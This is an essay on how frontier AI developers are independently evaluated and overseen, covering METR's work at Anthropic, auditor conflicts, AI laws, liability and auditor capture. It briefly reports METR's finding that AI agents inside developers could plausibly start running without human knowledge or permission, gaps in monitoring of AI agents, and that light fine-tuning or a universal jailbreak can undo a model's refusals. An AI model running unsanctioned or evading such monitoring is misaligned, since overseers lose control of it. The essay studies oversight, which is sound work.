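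Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early talks with Hugging Face.

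Other companies have made a looser promise. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, but President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

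These arrangements give evaluators very different amounts of power, and none gives them as much as an American bank examiner has.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What becomes public | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic | METR's reports, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
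| Accenture at Anthropic | Both companies are investing; no settled system yet | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet | Anthropic |
| White House Accord | Not settled | Apparently the developer | Apparently whatever the developer allows | The developer |
| US bank supervision | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees | The law | Little, since most findings are confidential | The supervisor can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice |

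Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can end METR's access. Banks, by contrast, can't dismiss an examiner whose findings they dislike, even though they pay for much of their own supervision. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and many friends at the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

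METR is more financially independent than most auditors. It says it relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free computing on those developers' models, which would be expensive to replace.

Accenture's position as an evaluator is more awkward because it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales in that business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no settled funding system and no standards for access or reporting, and accepts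 that it remains responsible for safety.

The US government has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has also written a framework for vetting models before release but does not plan to publish it. Keeping the framework secret may make it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but it also prevents everyone else from judging whether the test is any good.

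### What evaluators can publish

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. The company can still remove the evidence for them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. That is about 28 person-weeks, including some fifteen interviews and a review of internal data.

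METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. This uncertainty makes the underlying evidence especially useful to other researchers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

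The reason for the redactions is credible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But readers need the same details to check whether METR judged the evidence well. METR at least had the right to tell readers that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A second evaluator, or a government body, could read the full version and state publicly whether the conclusions follow from it. Readers would then no longer depend on one team's judgement, and the details would stay hidden from rivals.

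METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which counts against the view that it simply approves whatever the company writes. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A harder test will come if METR ever concludes that Anthropic should withhold a profitable model.

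METR has also described the compromises it makes to keep its access. In a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, it examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but not in a form that would be hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any participant could have left silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

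Each of those choices is understandable, but together they favour the companies. If three out of ten developers had serious problems and two of those three withdrew, the report would show serious problems at one developer in eight instead of three in ten. Requiring evaluators to name companies that withdraw would prevent this, although some companies might then refuse to take part at all.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She also expects published evidence to expose evaluators that are incompetent or too friendly, and to let developers copy each other's safety methods. She thinks it is too early to talk mainly of "verifying" what companies claim about losing control of AI, because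 the claims are too vague to prove wrong. An auditor can check accounts against accounting rules, but has no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is aligned.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who know where to look. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI found gaps in how the company monitored its AI agents, and OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring. That same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

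The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

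The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can let staff talk to an evaluator and still forbid them to send it certain files, and breaking that rule could be serious. But other employees also don't know exactly what the three did, so someone who has noticed a flaw in the monitoring may now decide not to risk mentioning it to METR, even if OpenAI wouldn't have objected. The dismissals could therefore make outside evaluation less effective even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

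A written agreement between the developer and the evaluator would help. It could specify in advance which staff may talk, through which channels and about what, with a presumption that no one is fired for an honest mistake. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't list nonprofit evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to one, such as METR, may have less protection.

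### What the law requires of each party

The new American laws deal mainly with large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares New York's law with those of California and Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | When it applies | What the developer must do | Outside check |
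|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The developer must disclose its use of outside evaluators but need not use any |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
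| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The Commission can evaluate the model, restrict its sale and fine the provider |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies. Under the other two state laws, a developer could write its own framework, judge its own compliance and publish the result without an outside check. A regulator might then discover a false statement only after something had gone wrong.

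New York's $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in the EU for conduct that would bring a $1 million fine in New York.

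EU law also gives different duties to the company that trains a model and the companies that change or use it. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and give businesses that build on it the information they need. Providers of the most capable models have the extra duties in the table. A business that makes a large enough change to a model takes on the provider's duties for that change. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model.

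Ordinary fine-tuning rarely reaches that threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to retrain it on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The insurer from the earlier examples might use 10 million, which is 500,000 times less. Yet Microsoft's tests showed that very little extra training can undo a model's refusals, so a customer could remove the developer's main safeguard and remain far below the threshold. A test based on how the modification changed the model's behaviour would address the actual danger, though it would be harder to apply.

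The Act also sets duties according to how a system is used, and it counts pricing life or health insurance as a high-risk use. An insurer that buys a pricing system from a software company is a deployer and has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs. If the insurer turns a general model into a pricing system itself, it becomes the provider of that system and has to manage its risks, test it and document it. The developer of the underlying model keeps its own duties in both cases. This division is sensible because the insurer knows how it sets prices and the developer knows how it trained the model.

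### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Regulators' duties don't decide who pays when someone gets hurt. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, often now called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take the precaution whenever it costs less than the harm, but may not take it if someone else has to pay.

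In the earlier example, a thief uses a stolen staff password to make the insurer's AI assistant write a fraudulent email to 4,000 policyholders. If such a fraud has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the policyholders $4 million, their expected loss is $200,000 a year. Four parties could act to reduce that loss.

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
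|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Second login check, and a manager's approval for mass email | $10,000 | $180,000 | $170,000 |
| Independent vendor | A filter for fraudulent messages | $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Developer | Make the model refuse to write messages that ask for bank details | $150,000 in refused work at the insurer | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Policyholders | Telephone the insurer before replying | $80,000 in time | $60,000 | −$20,000 |

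The developer's precaution is expensive here because the insurer often needs bank details to pay claims. On these figures the insurer is the least-cost avoider, and it would spend the $10,000 if a rule made it compensate policyholders. Without that rule, it might not spend the money, and policyholders would bear the loss. Once the insurer has taken its own precautions, only $20,000 of expected loss remains, so the vendor's filter would no longer be worth $60,000.

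The answer changes if the thief also needed a universal jailbreak that works on every product built on the model. If 2,000 businesses each paid $60,000 a year for a filter to stop it, they would spend $120 million a year. If the developer could fix its own classifier for $5 million, it would be the least-cost avoider for that part of the problem. It would also be the first to see the same attack on several customers. A court could hold the insurer responsible for its weak login and the developer responsible for ignoring a jailbreak it knew about. Making either one pay for all the damage would leave the other with too little reason to act.

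A small insurer has little power to change a large developer's standard terms, though in theory the companies could agree by contract that the developer will accept more of the risk and charge more in return. The policyholders aren't part of that negotiation. They may also be unable to prove what went wrong, because the insurer, the cloud platform and the developer each hold some of the logs.

A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. It is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence and lets courts order them to disclose evidence. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so the defrauded policyholders would have to rely on other laws.

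Liability works poorly for the largest dangers. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose only $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the damage, and it cannot fully compensate the victims. Requiring tests and audits beforehand therefore makes more sense for catastrophic risks than for frauds that an insurer can pay for.

### Whether paid auditors become captive

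An auditor that needs a developer's repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Bond ratings give unusually clear evidence because two agencies changed who paid them at different times. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the agencies' ratings of nearly 800 bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's was charging issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P was more generous where it stood to earn larger fees or where the borrower was weaker, as one would expect if money was the cause.

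Some evidence from financial auditing suggests that earning more from a client does not necessarily compromise an auditor's independence. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from selling other services to financially troubled companies were no less likely to warn that those companies might fail. The auditors may have worried more about lawsuits and their reputations than about losing a client.

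Those worries are probably weaker in AI safety. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, people know to blame the auditor. An evaluator that misses a flaw in a model's alignment may not be found out for years, and even then it can argue that nobody had a reliable test. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor $1 million in future profit, and a dishonest one would have a 5% chance of being discovered. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for honesty to be more profitable. If regular checks raised the chance of discovery to 25%, that threshold would fall to $4 million.

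After the Enron scandal, the US Congress tried to reduce these pressures with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, required the partner in charge to change every five years and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The White House Accord's board committee resembles part of this system. But a company's directors represent its shareholders, who generally want accurate accounts. The people at risk from a misaligned model may own no shares, and an honest safety report might lower the share price.

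Pollution audits are a closer comparison, because the victims are also outside the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and measured the pollution again at a sample of sites. They later rewarded auditors for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

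A similar scheme for AI could charge every large developer a levy. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $20 billion a year would pay $20 million, and it couldn't withhold the money after a bad report. A public body would assign evaluators for fixed terms and have a second team check some of their work. It could also bar evaluators from selling other services to the developers they assess, which would rule Accenture out of evaluating Anthropic unless it gave up that part of its business.

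Random assignment needs a large pool of evaluators, and only a handful have the expertise to assess a frontier AI model. Excluding everyone with a commercial tie or a close friend at the developer might leave one or two. Repeat measurements are also harder for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney, and an antivirus laboratory can rerun the same malware. There is no agreed instrument for measuring alignment, so a second team of AI evaluators would have to check the first team's evidence and reasoning, including whatever the developer had redacted.
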